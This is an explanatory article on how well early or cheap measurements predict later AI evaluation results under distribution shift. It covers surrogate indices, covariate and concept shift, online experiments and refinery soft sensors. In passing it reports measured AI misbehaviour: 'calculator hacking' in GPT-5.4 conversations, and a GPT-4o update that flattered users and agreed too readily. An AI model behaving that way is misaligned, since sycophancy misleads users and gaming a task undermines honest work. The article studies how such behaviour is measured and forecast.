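# Validity of proxy predictors under distribution shift in AI evaluation

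## What is being predicted, and from what?

In AI evaluation, a proxy predictor is a rule that uses early or cheap measurements of an AI system to forecast a result that comes later or costs more to measure. Developers use such rules to forecast how a language model will score at the end of training, or how often it will misbehave after public release. They fit the rules on past models and apply them to new ones, which usually differ in training data, size, training method or users. Any difference between the conditions of fitting and use is called a distribution shift, and a predictor that worked well before a shift can fail after it. Chemical plant operators faced this problem long before AI developers did, with soft sensors, which are models that estimate slow laboratory results from continuous instrument readings.

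### A training run at half-time

The Allen Institute for AI publishes unusually full records of how it trains its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors. The paper estimates the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per processor-hour.

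Suppose a developer with a run like this has reached day 28 and wants to know what the finished model will score on a set of hard mathematics problems and how often it will mislead people in real use. The finished model does not exist yet, so the developer has to predict both from the training loss curve so far and the results of some cheap tests on the half-trained model. The remaining four weeks will cost roughly $1.4 million, so a good forecast is worth having now.

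The loss curve and the cheap tests are fast signals, measurements available early or cheaply. The final score and the misbehaviour rate are slow outcomes, results that matter but arrive late or are expensive to measure. The developer takes past runs for which the fast signals x and the slow outcome y are both known, fits a rule f to them, and computes a prediction ŷ = f(x) for the current run. Once y is known, the residual is y − ŷ. If the forecast is 60 points and the final score is 54, the residual is −6.

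A series of residuals with the same sign suggests that the rule is wrong, but a single residual proves little. The developer can compute a residual only once the slow outcome is known, and so learns of a bad forecast after spending the money.

### How a language model comes about, and what developers can measure when

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes development as a sequence of stages that overlap in practice. After collecting and cleaning the data, developers pretrain the model on enormous amounts of text, from which it learns to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text held out from training, so lower is better. Developers have to run the model over that text separately, but this takes very little compute compared with training. The training loss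 is the same measure on the text the model is learning from, and it is calculated during training without a separate run. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model partway through training, and can run tests on those.

Many tests are not useful this early because small or barely trained models often score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Ettinger and colleagues therefore use bits per byte as a substitute for small models. It measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, divided by the answer's length in bytes. If the probability a model gives the correct answer rises from one in a thousand to one in twenty, the model will still usually get the question wrong, so its accuracy barely changes, but its bits per byte fall.

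Pretraining took about 47 of Olmo 3's 56 days, counting two short later phases, one on selected data such as mathematics and code ("midtraining") and one on long documents. At day 28, post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, has not yet begun. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, and in reinforcement learning, they reward outputs they want and penalise others. The reward may depend on human preferences or on something a program can check, such as the answer to a sum. Olmo 3's post-training took about nine days. For the fine-tuning step alone, the team tried four settings in parallel for 36 hours, then spent roughly 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints.

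Testing agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, costs far more. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, costs several hundred dollars, and a pass over its multimodal counterpart costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. At that price, a developer who ran the multimodal benchmark on a hundred checkpoints could spend $220,000. Time is also an obstacle. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) attributes about 34% and 41% of evaluation time on two agent benchmarks to the simulated environment, which runs while the model is idle.

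Before release, developers build the model into a product with filters, web access and other software. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system built around several models. A test of a model alone covers none of these additions. Developers can count how often the product misbehaves among its users only after release, and the count requires many conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. One misbehaviour they tracked, "calculator hacking", occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, or about one in 2,800, so a test with 300 typical prompts would miss it about nine times out of ten.

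Late checks can also mislead even when they agree with each other. OpenAI released an update of its GPT-4o model that proved sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI later recounted that, before the release, its offline evaluations generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the model in trials seemed to like it. The newsletter Interconnects AI estimates that the company had on the order of hundreds of signals to check, and notes that the people who tried the model by hand did sense a problem.

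### Proxy models, proxy treatments and proxy outcomes

Every forecast from fast signals swaps something affordable for something unaffordable. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, sort these swaps by what the researcher replaces. They start from the experiment that nobody can afford. Let ψ be the full training recipe, a some change to it (more mathematics in the training data, say) and y the outcome. The effect of the change is

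τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. Measuring this directly means training the full-size model several times both ways.

A researcher who uses a proxy model keeps the change and the outcome but trains with far less compute, on a scaled-down recipe ψ′. In the simplest version, the researcher assumes that τ(a, y; ψ′) equals τ(a, y; ψ). A more flexible version allows the effect to vary predictably with scale. Either way, the risk is to external validity, because the finding may not carry over to the case of interest. One team predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models that used a thousandth of the compute, but several groups found that such scaling rules hold only while the mix of training data stays the same. Checking whether a finding carries over requires a run at the larger scale, however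 many small models have been trained.

With a proxy treatment, the researcher replaces the change of interest with one that takes fewer resources. For example, to learn how much private text a model will leak after pretraining, privacy researchers often fine-tune a pretrained model on the text over several passes. This overstates the leak, because repetition makes models memorise text, whereas in pretraining they typically see each document once and tend to forget the early ones. König and colleagues class this as a threat to construct validity, because the experiment measures a real effect but not the one the researcher set out to measure.

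A proxy outcome, such as the loss or the score on a small part of a benchmark, replaces the result itself. Here too, the proxy may lack construct validity. Estimates from part of a benchmark fail for the best-performing models, which are usually the ones a developer most wants to know about.

The developer at day 28 can easily make all these swaps at once. The half-trained checkpoint is a proxy model, because König and colleagues count shortened training as a variant of a smaller model. A quick fine-tune of that checkpoint to preview the later assistant is a proxy treatment, and the cheap test set is a proxy outcome. A forecast that uses all three has the weaknesses of each.

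### What makes a measurement valid

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can judge whether the loss, or a given benchmark, is a valid measurement only after naming the claim it is meant to support. It cites the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

Their example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can also solve textbook exercises in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert, since human reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability. The first claim concerns what they call a criterion, which one can measure directly. The second concerns a construct, an abstract quality that one can assess only through indicators.

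The developer's two questions are both about criteria, provided someone specifies how to count misbehaviour. ("Is the model trustworthy?" would be about a construct.) The most relevant property for criteria is predictive validity, which is whether the measurement predicts the later result. A test can have predictive validity even when people disagree about what it measures, so the training loss can be useful although no user cares about it. But a record of good predictions supports a forecast only to the extent that the conditions it came from persist.

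The slow outcome needs the same scrutiny. Williams and colleagues used another language model to label the conversations, and they fixed its instructions before release and reused them afterwards. If they had changed the instructions in between, the measured rate could have changed even if the behaviour had not.

### Two ways for conditions to change

Suppose a household predicts its heating bill from the outdoor temperature, using a rule based on several mild winters. In a harsh winter, temperatures are lower, but a given temperature still leads to the same bill. This is covariate shift, in which the fast signals take different values but their relation to the slow outcome is unchanged. The rule may still fail, because the household has never checked it in such cold. If the boiler already runs at full power at −20 °C, a further drop adds nothing to the bill, so a straight line fitted to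 mild winters will overestimate it.

Next year the winter is mild again, but the price of gas has doubled, so the same temperature now goes with twice the bill. This change in the relation between temperature and bill is called concept shift. More data from the old years would only make the household more confident in a wrong prediction.

In training, covariate shift occurs when a run reaches a lower loss than any earlier run. Concept shift occurs when the same loss corresponds to a different score after a change in data or method. The developer can see an unusually low loss immediately, but can't detect a changed relation between loss and score until some final scores come in. To rely on the old relation before then, the developer has to assume comparability, which means that the relation is the same in the old and new settings. Forecasting what an intervention will do often also requires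 assuming surrogacy, which means that the intervention affects the outcome only through the signals.

### Ranking, direction and value

A predictor can be right about the order of several candidates, about whether an outcome will rise or fall, or about the actual number. Under a distribution shift, it can still be right about one of these while being wrong about another. The table gives misbehaviours per 100,000 conversations for three invented models. The developer fitted the predictor on the product's old users, and the product then opened to a new group who make riskier requests.

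| Model | Predicted | Actual, old users | Actual, new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 | 33 |
| B | 20 | 19 | 57 |
| C | 40 | 42 | 126 |

The forecast ranks the models correctly, with A best and C worst, but its values are wrong by a factor of about three. That error doesn't matter to a developer who only has to choose among the candidates. However, a developer whose policy is to release nothing above 50 per 100,000 would approve all three models based on the forecast, when only A meets the limit.

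Whether a forecast gets the direction of change right depends on the point of comparison. Suppose the current model had a rate of 30 with the old users, and A and B are forecast to improve on it, but both come out above 30 with the new users. If the developer also measures the current model on the new users and finds a rate of 90, A and B are improvements after all. A ranking can also change with the users. If the new users had mostly asked for medical advice and A had been bad at it, the order of A and B could have flipped.

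Williams and colleagues score the direction of a change in rate separately from the value of the new rate for this kind of reason, and treat predicting the value as the more ambitious goal. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, their method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Its largest error in value was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, where it forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2.

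### The persistence forecast

The simplest forecast, called the persistence forecast, ignores the fast signals and predicts that the next value will equal the last observed one. For the weather, it predicts that tomorrow will be like today. If a predictor, however sophisticated, is no more accurate than this, the fast signals have so far added nothing to what the developer already knew.

A predictor can look better than it is if it isn't compared with a forecast of no change. Across 60 pairs of misbehaviour type and release, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 (on a logarithmic scale) between predicted and actual rates. But a forecast of no change will also correlate well if some misbehaviours are common in every release and others are rare in every release. They made the comparison for GPT-5.4. Their method came closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate did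 for 11 of 20 types, but on average it was no better. A forecast of no change is hard to beat when rates are stable, but it misses every change. Their method was closer for 8 of the 11 types whose rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and for only 3 of the 9 whose rate had changed less.

A checkpoint's score can suddenly become a poor predictor of later scores when training enters a new stage. *How2Everything* (2026) tracks scores on a benchmark of how-to procedures across the checkpoints of earlier Olmo models. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 8.84 to 10.43 over the last fifth of pretraining, so using the first score to predict the second would have been off by less than two points. The model then scored 22.29 after midtraining and 27.36 after post-training. The 1-billion-parameter model fell from 6.39 to 5.96 in post-training. That drop is small enough to be noise, but a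 developer who used the small model as a proxy for the larger one would have expected no gain from post-training.

When a new model misbehaves in a way that nobody has counted before, there is no last value to carry forward. For such cases, Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. A developer who predicts less accurately than that group probably does not understand how the test results generalise.

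## When does a prediction carry over to new conditions?

### Covariate and concept shift in symbols

From past cases, a developer can estimate the joint distribution P(x, y), which is the probability of each combination of fast signals x and slow outcome y. It splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) is how often each signal value x occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each outcome y is at a given signal value. Covariate shift means that P(x) changes between the old and new conditions while P(y | x) stays the same. Concept shift means that P(y | x) changes, whether or not P(x) also changes.

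Covariate shift has a standard repair, which is to reweight the old cases until their signals occur as often as they do in the new setting. Each old case gets the weight w(x) = P(x | new) / P(x | old). The average outcome in the new setting is then

If the expected outcome y for each input x is the same under old and new conditions (no concept shift), the expected outcome under new conditions equals an average over the old conditions, with each outcome weighted by w(x) = P(x | new) / P(x | old):
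E[y | new] = Σₓ P(x | new) · E[y | x, new]
= Σₓ P(x | new) · E[y | x, old] (no concept shift)
= Σₓ P(x | old) · w(x) · E[y | x, old] (definition of w)
= E[w(x) · y | old].

Suppose an assistant misbehaves in 5 of every 100,000 everyday conversations and 50 of every 100,000 medical ones. If 80% of the old users' conversations are everyday and 20% are medical, the overall rate is 14 per 100,000. Among the new users, the shares are 40% and 60%. Dividing each new share by the old one gives everyday conversations a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and medical ones a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The reweighted rate is 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 + 3 × 0.2 × 50 = 32 per 100,000, which is correct for the new users.

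Reweighting works only where old and new signal values overlap. If the new users ask legal questions and the old users never did, computing the weight would require dividing by zero, and the old conversations contain no information about how the assistant handles those questions. Scarce overlap is nearly as bad. If legal questions made up one in 10,000 old conversations and make up one in ten new ones, each old legal conversation counts a thousand times, so a handful of cases determines the estimate. Reweighting also cannot help when a training run has a lower loss than any earlier run, because there is no overlap on that signal.

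Whether a shift is covariate or concept also depends on what the developer measures. In the earlier example of three models whose misbehaviour rates tripled with a new group of users, the same forecast went with a higher rate, which is concept shift. But suppose the rate for each kind of request had stayed the same, and the new users simply made more of the risky kinds. With k for the kind of request,

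P(y | x) = Σₖ P(y | x, k) · P(k | x),

so P(y | x) changes whenever P(k | x) does, even if P(y | x, k) is stable. A developer who had included k among the signals would have faced only covariate shift and could have reweighted. The price of measuring more signals is that fewer old cases match any new one on all of them.

### Surrogacy and comparability

The developer often wants to forecast the effect of a change, such as a new training recipe. Medical researchers have long had this problem in trials where survival takes years to observe. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice gave a condition under which an early measurement can stand in for such an outcome. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang built on his condition in *The Surrogate Index*, first circulated in 2019, to combine two incomplete data sets.

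The method uses two datasets. The first comes from a new experiment, in which the researcher assigns a change at random (a = 1 with the change, a = 0 without) and measures the early signals s, but does not yet have the slow outcome y. The second is a set of old cases with s and y but no record of a. Both include background facts b that were settled before the change, such as a model's size, so the fast signals x now consist of s and b. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) restates the method's assumptions as independence conditions, where ⫫ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given".

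- Randomisation: a ⫫ (s(a), y(a)) | b, new. Within the experiment, chance alone decides which of two cases with the same background gets the change.
- Surrogacy: a ⫫ y | s, b, new. For someone who already knows s and b, learning whether a case got the change adds nothing to the forecast of y.
- Comparability: g ⫫ y | s, b, where g records whether a case is old or new. The same signals and background go with the same distribution of outcomes in both settings, so there is no concept shift.

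Together they identify the effect. Leaving out b to keep the lines short, the average outcome under a is

E[y(a) | new]
= E[y | a, new] (randomisation)
= E[ E[y | s, a, new] | a, new ] (averaging over the signals that occur under a)
= E[ E[y | s, new] | a, new ] (surrogacy)
= E[ E[y | s, old] | a, new ] (comparability).

The inner function, μ(s) = E[y | s, old], is the surrogate index. The researcher can fit it on the old cases and average it over the signals in each arm of the experiment, provided the old cases cover those signal values. The estimated effect is the difference between the two averages. If there are background facts b, the researcher follows the same steps within each group of cases that share b, then averages over the groups.

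Suppose s is the share of low-compute test questions that a half-trained model answers correctly, y is the finished model's score on hard problems, and the old runs give the index μ(s) = 0.2 + 0.6s. If a new recipe raises s from 0.5 to 0.7, the index rises from 0.50 to 0.62, so the predicted effect on y is +0.12.

### How the conditions fail

If comparability fails, μ describes the wrong setting. Which predictions are wrong depends on how the relation between s and the final score has changed. Suppose better post-training has raised the final score by 0.10 at every value of s. The true scores are then 0.60 and 0.72, so both forecasts are too low, but the predicted effect of +0.12 is still right because the error cancels in the difference. If the slope has also changed, the predicted effect is wrong too.

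Comparability can fail even if nothing in the world has changed between the two sets of data. In Hung and Chen's job training example, a person's unmeasured ability may affect both whether they enrol and how much they later earn. People in the old data chose whether to enrol, but the experiment assigns them at random. People with the same early earnings can therefore have a different mix of abilities in the two datasets, and so different later earnings.

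Surrogacy fails most plainly when the change affects y by a route that bypasses s. Suppose the new recipe also makes the model harder to improve in post-training, which lowers y by 0.20 without affecting s. The developer expected y to rise from 0.50 to 0.62, but it falls to 0.62 − 0.20 = 0.42. This is called the surrogate paradox. The change improves the signal, and a better signal went with a better outcome in every old case, yet the change makes the outcome worse. If the effect that bypasses s had lowered y by less than 0.12, the developer would have predicted the right direction but the wrong value. Because the experiment records a but not y, and the old data record y but not a, no analysis of the two can identify an effect that bypasses s, as Hung and Chen point out.

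Even when every bypass is closed, a prediction can fail to carry over if the signal and the outcome share a common cause, called a confounder. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives the example of a streaming service, where people with more free time both watch more (the signal) and keep their subscriptions longer (the outcome).

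As an invented example, let u be a user's free time, s = u + a the hours watched, and y = s + 2u a loyalty score, where a is 1 for users with the change and 0 for the rest. The change adds one hour of viewing and affects loyalty only through viewing, so its true effect on y is +1. In old data without the change, s equals u, so y = 3s and the surrogate index predicts an effect of +3. The index fails because users with the same s can now differ in u. At five hours of viewing, a user without the change has u = 5 and y = 15, while a user with it has u = 4 and y = 13. Knowing a therefore still helps to predict y at a given s, which violates surrogacy.

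Bibaut and colleagues note that the paradox can occur here too. Suppose a change adds four hours of viewing for the half of users who would have stayed anyway and removes one hour for the other half, some of whom then cancel. Average viewing rises by an hour and a half, but the number of subscribers falls.

### Correcting for a hidden common cause

A company that has run many randomised experiments can learn the effect of s on y from those instead of from ordinary user data. Random assignment is unrelated to free time, so if an experiment raises viewing by one hour and average loyalty by one point, the slope is 1, not 3. Econometricians call a past experiment used this way an instrument. Bibaut and colleagues look for a function h such that y − h(s) averages zero within every past treatment group, and develop an estimator for companies with many small experiments. In that setting, the usual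 method can stay biased no matter how many experiments there are. The basic version of their method assumes that the signal and the confounder contribute additively to y and that the treatments had no bypass, although an extended version allows some bypass.

Hung and Chen propose a correction for old data that contain no experiments. They need two stand-ins for the hidden confounder u. One, w, is a noisy measure of u that has no other connection with the change or the signals, such as a test score from before a job training programme. The other, z, also carries information about u but has no connection with y once one accounts for s and u. Their suggestion is a survey of job-search confidence after the programme. They then look for a function h, the proximal surrogate index, that satisfies

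E[y | z, s, b, old] = E[h(w, s, b) | z, s, b, old].

Adding w to an ordinary regression would correct too little, because w is noisy. But among cases with the same s and b, z can be related to y only through u. The size of that relation therefore shows how much u matters, and h has to reproduce it using w. In the streaming example, if w equals free time on average, the solution is h = s + 2w. Random assignment leaves the average of w unchanged, so h gives the correct effect of +1. (To learn h, the researcher needs old data in which viewing and free time don't move in lockstep.)

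Hung and Chen tested this on Job Corps, a randomised evaluation of job training for disadvantaged young Americans. They randomly split the participants into two samples and hid the fourth-year outcomes in one and the training assignment in the other. They then predicted the fourth-year effect from earnings and employment in years two and three. Their w was whether a participant had a high-school equivalency certificate, and their z was whether the participant's mother tongue was English.

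| Method | Effect on weekly earnings (standard error) | Effect on share of weeks employed (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment itself | $15.30 (5.49) | 2.87 points (1.14) |
| Standard surrogate index | $7.05 (3.70) | 0.80 points (0.67) |
| Surrogate index with w and z as ordinary variables | $7.30 (3.69) | 0.84 points (0.67) |
| Proximal surrogate index | $16.43 (7.92) | 3.50 points (1.96) |

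The proximal estimates are close to the experimental ones, while the standard index captures less than half of the effect. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 95% interval around the proximal estimate for earnings runs from about $1 to $32, which includes the standard index's estimate. The random split guaranteed comparability, so the test doesn't show how the method performs when conditions change. The method also assumes that a person's mother tongue has no connection with later earnings beyond ability and recent work history, which is open to doubt. A developer using this method would need to defend a similar assumption about two measurements of a model.

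### Why fast signals cannot reveal concept shift

All these methods assume that some relation learned from old cases still holds, which the fast signals can't confirm. Suppose a new recipe raises s to 0.7 in two worlds and every other fast signal is also the same, but y becomes 0.62 in one world and 0.42 in the other. A method that uses only the old cases and the new signals must give the same forecast in both, so it is off by at least 0.10 in one of them. Collecting more signals of the same kind does not help, because P(x) is the same in both worlds and only P(y | x) differs.

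In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Shai Ben-David and colleagues studied a learner that has signals and outcomes for old cases but only signals for new ones. They proved that even if P(y | x) is unchanged, no learning method can guarantee accurate predictions for the new cases unless further conditions hold. Similarity between the distributions of old and new signals isn't enough by itself, and neither is the existence of a rule in the family under consideration that does well in both settings.

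*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) shows that, without assumptions about the shift, estimating an existing predictor's accuracy in a new setting is as hard as finding the best predictor for that setting. Every method that estimates accuracy without outcomes from the new setting therefore depends on such an assumption, stated or not.

A change in the signals is therefore a good reason to check a predictor, but stable signals are no proof that it still works.

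### If the shifts are random

Although a developer can't see concept shift in the fast signals, it affects some predictors less than others. *Learning Under Random Distributional Shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2024) studies shifts made up of many small, unrelated changes, as in a labour market. Its main application is placing asylum seekers in regions where they are likely to find work. For new arrivals, the data include only background facts b. A recent cohort also has a short-term outcome s, such as employment in the first year. Only an older cohort has the long-term outcome y, such as employment over two years. An AI developer is in much the same position with one model about to ship, one that has been out for a month and one that has been out for a year. The paper compares three strategies.

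- Standard: A(b) = E[y | b, older]. Predict the right outcome from the oldest data.
- Proxy: B(b) = E[s | b, recent]. Predict the short-term outcome from more recent data and use it in place of y.
- Hybrid: C(b) = E[ E[y | s, b, older] | b, recent ]. Learn from the older cohort how s and b predict y, use this to fill in the missing y for the recent cohort, and then predict the filled-in values from b.

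In their model, the joint distribution of s and y at a given b changes by a random amount from one cohort to the next. The changes average zero and have no momentum, so one says nothing about the direction of the next. An outcome with probability p moves with variance κp(1 − p), where κ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the shift. The distribution of b can change freely as long as the same values remain possible. Let κ₁ be the strength of the shift from the older to the recent cohort, and κ₂ from the recent to the present one. With unlimited data, and ignoring a small term in κ₁κ₂, the mean squared errors are

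A: κ₁ · E[(y − E[y | b])²] + K
B: E[(E[y − s | b])²] + κ₁ · E[(y − s − E[y − s | b])²] + K
C: κ₁ · E[(y − E[y | s, b])²] + K,

where K = κ₂ · E[(y − E[y | b])²]. The averages are over the older cohort, and s has first been put on the same scale as y.

K comes from the latest shift, which affects every strategy equally because nobody has outcomes from the present cohort yet. The strategies differ in how much error the earlier shift causes. Under A, that shift acts on all the variation in y that b leaves unexplained. Under C, it acts only on the variation that b and s together leave unexplained, which can never be larger. B has an additional error even without any shift, because s and y are different outcomes.

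Suppose that y has a variance of 1 given b and 0.36 given both b and s, and that both shifts have strength 0.1. The error is then 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.20 for A and 0.036 + 0.1 = 0.136 for C. If y − s has a variance of 0.4 at a given b, the error for B is 0.14 when the average of s is right at every b, and 0.23 when that average is typically off by 0.3.

A further theorem drops the formula for the variance but requires comparability over time, meaning that P(y | s, b) is the same in all three cohorts. Under this assumption, the hybrid is at least as accurate as either alternative.

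For the asylum data, Bansak and colleagues treated people who arrived in the Netherlands between June and August 2018 as the present cohort, and used only outcomes that would have been available by then. The hybrid's mean squared error was 20–25% smaller than that of the other two strategies. When they used the predictions to assign people to the country's 35 labour market regions, the hybrid also gave the largest estimated gain in employment, closely followed by the proxy strategy. They then scrambled the short-term outcome for half the people. This hurt the proxy strategy badly and the hybrid less, so the hybrid still did better than the standard strategy. When they instead added extra shift to the older data, the proxy strategy did slightly better than the hybrid, but the difference was not statistically significant.

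The early-childhood data cover 3,033 pupils in Tennessee. The researchers predicted second-grade test scores (y), using four different earlier measurements as s, ranging from kindergarten attendance (correlation with y of 0.18) to first-grade scores (0.81). The hybrid roughly matched or beat the alternatives throughout. With a first-grade mathematics score as s (correlation 0.72), it explained more than twice as much of the variation as the standard strategy once the shift was strong. But the researchers created this shift artificially by shuffling background facts among pupils, which leaves the relation between earlier and later scores intact and so favours the hybrid. The Dutch data are better evidence because the shift in them was real.

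The hybrid can also do worse than the simpler strategies. If something unusual such as a pandemic affects only the recent cohort, the older data may describe the present better. With limited data and a very small shift, either simpler strategy may do better. Bansak and colleagues also warn that a large shock, such as a new technology, could make all historical data useless. AI developers deliberately change their data and methods to push results in a chosen direction, so the assumption that changes average zero and have no momentum is doubtful from one generation of models to the next.

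### What online experimenters have found

Companies that run websites and apps have more practical experience with surrogates than AI developers. They test thousands of changes a year, each for days or weeks, but care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It notes that chatbot developers may face a similar problem when they adjust a model or its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives.

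The participants largely agreed that the surrogate paradox is rare in their work. In one Netflix analysis of 200 tests, the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. But there is little systematic public evidence. Companies seldom run long experiments, and they usually stop a test early if the change looks very bad or very good, so the changes with long-term data are a selected group.

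Many of the known reversals also involve the quality of content. Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active. YouTube did the opposite and demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above the comparison group's. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, which the users who tried it before release seemed to like, resembles the Facebook case.

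Effects change in size more often than in sign. A notification badge at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. At the music service Pandora, the effect of more advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

The participants found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the same measure that matters in the long run. Like a persistence forecast, this surrogate assumes that the effect seen so far will continue. It does poorly for rare events such as travel bookings, and for new products or radical changes. The participants mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the right decision, which is an easier standard than predicting the size of an effect.

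Surrogates also tend to work only for the kind of change they were learned from. A rule learned from experiments with notifications can mislead when applied to a change in ranking. Sigerson and colleagues describe an example of how optimising a signal can destroy its predictive value. Suppose activity on day 7 predicted activity on day 60 in past experiments. A team that starts sending notifications every seven days will raise day-7 activity without the usual effect on day-60 activity. The signal still counts active users accurately, but the reason it predicted later activity is gone.

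Many product changes are permanent, but standard surrogate methods estimate what happens later if the change stops when the test does. A new recommendation algorithm, for example, keeps affecting users after the test, and signals from the test period can't capture that continuing effect. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead chains short predictions together, using each period's signals to predict the next period's, with the change in force throughout. In two experiments at the messaging service WeChat, each with over a million users, this reduced bias by 59.8% on average compared with two simple forecasting methods. The method still assumes that each period's signals capture all the ways earlier treatment affects later outcomes.

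Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, tested surrogacy and comparability on 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. If both conditions held and the relations were linear, the effects of changes should develop over time in the same way as the outcomes themselves. A statistical test rejected this (p = 2.3 × 10⁻⁵). They also compared each experiment's 50 closest matches, judged by their early effects, with all the others. For about 77% of roughly 1,000 metrics, the relation between early and late effects differed significantly between the two groups. Many of these metrics come from the same experiments, so the results are far from independent, but they are evidence against using one rule for all experiments.

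Hartog and colleagues therefore treat each past experiment as a single case. They find the past experiments whose early effects most resemble those of the new one, fit a model within that group that predicts the late effect from the early effects, and apply it to the new experiment. In their test, they used effects from days 6 to 19 to predict the effect on day 55, always training on earlier experiments and predicting later ones. Their method was more accurate than predicting the outcome with the change and the outcome without it, then subtracting. They could not compare it directly with the standard surrogate index, which requires data on individual users.

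The method no longer needs surrogacy to hold for individual users, but it assumes that new experiments come from the same population as old ones. A change unlike any earlier one may have no good match. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company needs at least some long-run experiments to validate any surrogate. Hartog and colleagues note that enlarging the archive of experiments can make predictions better or worse, because it offers better matches but also brings in older experiments from conditions that may no longer apply.

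## How do chemical plants predict slow laboratory results?

Refineries measure temperature, pressure and flow continuously, but they test product quality in the laboratory much less often. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual interval between laboratory samples as 8 or 24 hours. If an impurity starts to rise just after a sample, the plant can make a whole shift's worth of bad product before anyone knows. A soft sensor provides continuous estimates of quality between samples. Once engineers trust it, they may connect it to a control loop that adjusts the plant automatically, and a wrong estimate then affects the product as well as the records.

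Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues (2021), in *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry*, worked on two such sensors at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava. One is for a distillation column in the fluid catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil fractions into more valuable products such as gasoline. The column separates hydrocarbons with three carbon atoms, which leave at the top, from those with four or five, which leave at the bottom. The slow outcome is the laboratory measurement of the main impurity in the bottom product. More than two years of records contain 32,061 sets of instrument readings but only 181 laboratory results.

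### Building a soft sensor

Engineers start by choosing inputs, preferably from knowledge of the process. The refinery's existing sensor, which the researchers used as their reference, has three:

ŷ = a₀ + a₁·p + a₂·T + a₃·Q/F.

Here p and T are the pressure and temperature at the bottom of the column, Q is the heat supplied there, and F is the flow of feed into the column. A liquid's boiling point at a given pressure depends on its composition, so p and T together carry information about the impurity. The researchers had eleven candidate inputs. Without process knowledge to narrow down the candidates, engineers can use an algorithm such as LASSO, which fits a linear formula with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty sets many coefficients to zero, which drops those inputs from the formula.

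The records also need cleaning. Mojto and colleagues removed 1,207 sets of readings from a shutdown, after checking with the operators, and a statistical filter then flagged another 6,917 as outliers. Such a filter can also discard genuine but rare operating conditions, leaving the sensor untrained on them.

Next, engineers have to pair each laboratory result with the readings from the moment the sample left the pipe, which may be hours before the laboratory reported it. They usually discard readings that have no matching result, which would leave fewer than 1% of the readings in the cracking data. Material also takes time to move through the equipment, so the most informative reading may be an earlier one. Chen, Li and Zio (2026), in *Causal Feature Selection Framework for Stable Soft Sensor Modeling*, studied a similar column, a debutanizer, where the outcome is the butane left in the bottom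 product. One of their methods selected readings of the reflux (liquid returned to the top of the column) from 11 to 38 time steps before the prediction.

Then comes the fitting. Plant instruments tend to move together, which causes trouble for ordinary least squares. Suppose two neighbouring thermometers almost always agree. Least squares may give them coefficients of +50 and −49, which works as long as they agree, but if the first drifts by a tenth of a degree, the estimate moves by 5 units. Partial least squares avoids this by combining the inputs before fitting. With the inputs X and outcome y centred and put on a common scale, it computes

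w = Xᵀy / ‖Xᵀy‖, t = Xw.

The method weights each input in X in proportion to how strongly it varies with the outcome y, then adds the weighted inputs to get t. It regresses y on t, subtracts what t explains from both X and y, and repeats the procedure for as many sums as the engineer wants. With one sum, if the two thermometers have a total effect of 1, each gets a coefficient of about 0.5, so the same drift moves the estimate by only 0.05. Principal component regression is similar, but it chooses the sums that capture most of the variation in the inputs, without using y.

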